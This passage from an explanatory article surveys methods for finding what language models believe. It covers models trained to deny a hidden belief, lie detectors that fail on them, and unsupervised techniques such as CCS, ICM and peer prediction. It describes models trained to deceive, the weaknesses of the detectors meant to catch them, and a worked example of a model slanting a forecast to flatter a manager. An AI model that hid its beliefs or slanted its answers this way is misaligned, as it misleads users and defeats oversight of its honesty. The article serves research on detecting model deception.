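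So Cooney and colleagues trained 13 new models that state a hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. Some, for example, believe that the user is female but deny knowing the user's gender. To check whether the belief extended beyond the training examples, they gave the models tasks that depended on it but didn't ask about it. In one task, a user asks for a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery, and the form of "I went" depends on the speaker's gender. The models built on Qwen 3.6 27B used their trained assumption about the user's gender in 78% of such tasks. This is the same strategy as inferring a model's credence in a rate cut from its advice to borrowers.

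They then tested four lie detectors on these models and on ordinary models that a prompt had induced to lie about trivia. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so guessing gives 0.50. The table gives the median results for three of the detectors.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
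| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The probe on the answer did slightly better than the table suggests. It still scored a trained lie higher than an honest answer about 75% of the time, so part of the problem was the cutoff for calling something a lie. The researchers had set that cutoff using ordinary answers, and it no longer fitted.

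The fourth detector, a language model that reads the written reasoning, reached 0.82 on the trained lies. This score overstates how well it detects lies, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning. The problem is hard to avoid, because proving that a model is lying requires showing what it believes, and that already requires some way of detecting the lie. A test set built this way can't include lies that nobody knows how to detect.

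Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they might help in an audit alongside other tools. Their detectors also classify each answer without measuring the credence behind it.

### Using consistency to find beliefs

Some methods search for a model's beliefs without using known answers, which would be valuable for questions that nobody can answer yet. They use the fact that beliefs about what is true should be consistent with each other, whereas most other patterns in a model's activations don't have to be.

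Collin Burns and colleagues introduced the best-known of these methods, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They take a yes-or-no question and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No". They record the model's activations for both versions, x⁺ and x⁻, and train a probe that turns each into a probability, p. For each pair, the probe's loss is:

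[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would make this term zero, so the second term penalizes the smaller of the two probabilities. Training minimizes the average loss over all pairs without using the correct answers. The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so someone has to work that out afterwards.

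The CCS loss is lowest when the two probabilities are 1 and 0, even where a sensible forecaster would be unsure. For our central bank question, probabilities of 0.62 and 0.48 would have a loss of 0.24. The coherent pair 0.57 and 0.43 would still have a loss of 0.18, while 1 and 0 would have none. CCS might sort claims into true and false, but it isn't designed to recover a moderate credence, so we shouldn't read its output as the model's credence.

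### Why consistency may not find truth

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) showed that features other than truth can also minimize the loss. Suppose a probe gives the "Yes" version of a question probability 1 and the "No" version 0 if the question mentions Germany, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, even though the probabilities don't depend on which answer is correct. The same construction works for any yes-or-no feature of the questions.

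In the experiments, the probes seemed to find whichever feature was most prominent, and this was often something other than knowledge. So even if a simple probe can only find features that the activations represent clearly, and truth may be one of the few, the probe may still find a different one.

In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2025) tested CCS and a probe trained on labelled sentences, and found that both failed to generalize in very basic ways. For example, the probes did badly on negated sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France". This is a serious problem for a method based on consistency, because a probe can give opposite answers to "Yes" and "No" in training and still mishandle "not" in a new sentence. They also argue that these methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if models have beliefs.

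*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) later solved part of this problem by sorting the activations into groups and standardizing each group separately before training the probe. If one group of questions mentions Germany and another doesn't, this removes much of the difference that the probe could detect instead of the model's beliefs. It doesn't help the probe distinguish the model's own beliefs from those the model attributes to somebody else. Probes trained with labels have also improved, although even Mendozza and Søgaard's were only moderately coherent.

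### Labels that predict each other

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) uses the model's own predictions instead of a probe. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a large set of unlabelled claims, such as proposed solutions to maths problems, and search for the "true" and "false" labels that fit together best. They score a set of labels D by:

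U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is the sum, over all claims, of the log probability that the model gives to a claim's label in D when shown all the other claims with their labels. It is high when the model can predict each label from the rest. I(D) counts logical conflicts, such as two different answers to one problem that are both labelled "true". α sets the balance between the two terms.

Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm improves them step by step:

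1. Label a few claims at random, usually eight, and resolve any conflicts.
2. Pick another claim and give it the label that the model finds most likely given the others.
3. If this creates a conflict, try the consistent ways of labelling the conflicting claims and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises U(D). If it lowers U(D), keep it only with some probability, which is smaller for larger drops and shrinks as the search goes on.

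The algorithm repeats steps 2 to 4 until the set is labelled. It can return to earlier claims, so it can correct bad labels among the random ones it started with. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

Predictability affects the score far more than logical consistency does. Suppose the model predicts each of four labels with probability 0.9 under one labelling and 0.5 under another. With α at its usual starting value of 50, the first labelling scores about 118 points higher, while a logical conflict between two claims lowers the score by only two points. This is why the algorithm needs a separate step to resolve conflicts.

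The table compares ICM with CCS and with training on labels from people or an answer key. The figures are percentages of correct answers on new examples.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on provided labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution right? | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Is this answer to a trick question true? | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
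| Which blog post did a man write? | not given | 79.7 | 80.5 |

People got only about 60% right on the blog posts, so ICM can bring out abilities that human labellers lack. In the third task, each provided label came from a single human annotator, and ICM did better than those labels.

Wen and colleagues offer mutual predictability as an answer to Farquhar and colleagues. Many features can satisfy a few logical rules, but mutual predictability also requires the labels to form a pattern that the model recognizes. The trick questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, offer some support, because labels based on popular belief would have done badly on them. But "what a careful fact-checker would say" is also a pattern the model can recognize, and it gives the same labels as truth on most questions.

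ICM can only find concepts that the model already connects with the task. When the researchers counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better, ICM did no better than chance. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains this dependence theoretically. It treats coherence as the probability that a pretrained model gives to a whole set of answers together, and proves that improving coherence works when the model closely approximates the process that produced the data. ICM should therefore find falsehoods if the model has learned a consistent set of them.

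That could be an advantage for someone interested in honesty, because an honest report can be wrong. One result suggests that ICM's mistakes aren't arbitrary. Wen and colleagues made another set of labels that was exactly as accurate as ICM's but had its errors in random places, and the model learned less from it. They suspect that ICM's labels are closer to how the model already understands the task. If so, the labels are evidence about the model as well as about the maths problems.

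### Scoring answers against another model's

Peer prediction also works without an answer key, and is closer to a scoring rule. Instead of waiting for the outcome, it scores an answer by how well it helps to predict somebody else's. Suppose one model argues that the bank will cut rates. Before reading this, a judge gives a probability of 0.5 that another model will also predict a cut, and after reading it, 0.7. If the other model does predict a cut, the answer earns:

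ln 0.7 − ln 0.5 = 0.34

An empty answer wouldn't change the judge's prediction, so it would get no reward. In theory, this reward makes honesty a good strategy as long as the other models are honest too.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) tested the approach on Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, using a much weaker 7-billion-parameter model as the judge. Across 85 subjects, the larger models earned higher scores, and scores rose with accuracy. The theory applies to models trained on this reward, but the method also seemed to work on models that weren't.

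This shows that peer prediction can separate better answers from worse ones, even with a weak judge, but not that a high-scoring answer is what the model believes. Two models trained on much the same text may share mistakes or a tendency to flatter investors, in which case one model's exaggerated forecast predicts the other's very well.

### When the neutral answers already conflict

None of the methods that work without an answer key can determine whether a model's honest estimate is 0.62 or 0.52. ICM returns only "true" or "false", so it doesn't distinguish between two estimates above 0.5. Comparing neutral and pressured answers can't determine the exact estimate either, but it can detect some dishonest reports without it.

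Suppose the model's neutral answers average 0.62 when the claim is worded positively and imply a probability of 0.52 for the same claim when it is negated, each with a standard deviation of 0.03. The 0.85 the model gave the manager is more than seven standard deviations above the higher figure. If we can rule out that her remark changed the model's belief, 0.85 misstates that belief, whether the model's credence is 0.62, 0.52, or a credal set between them.

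The case is harder when a manager who has bet against a cut asks the same positively worded question. The model answers 0.52 instead of its usual 0.62. This shift is also more than three standard deviations, so the pressure probably changed the answer. But when someone neutral asks the model about the chance of no cut, its answers also imply a 0.52 chance of a cut.

If the model has a separate credence in each context, it believed 0.62 here and reported something else to please her. If it has a credal set from 0.52 to 0.62, it chose the end of the range she would like, so its answer is slanted but not false. If it has no credence, it hasn't misreported one, though she would still do better to ask again without mentioning the bet.
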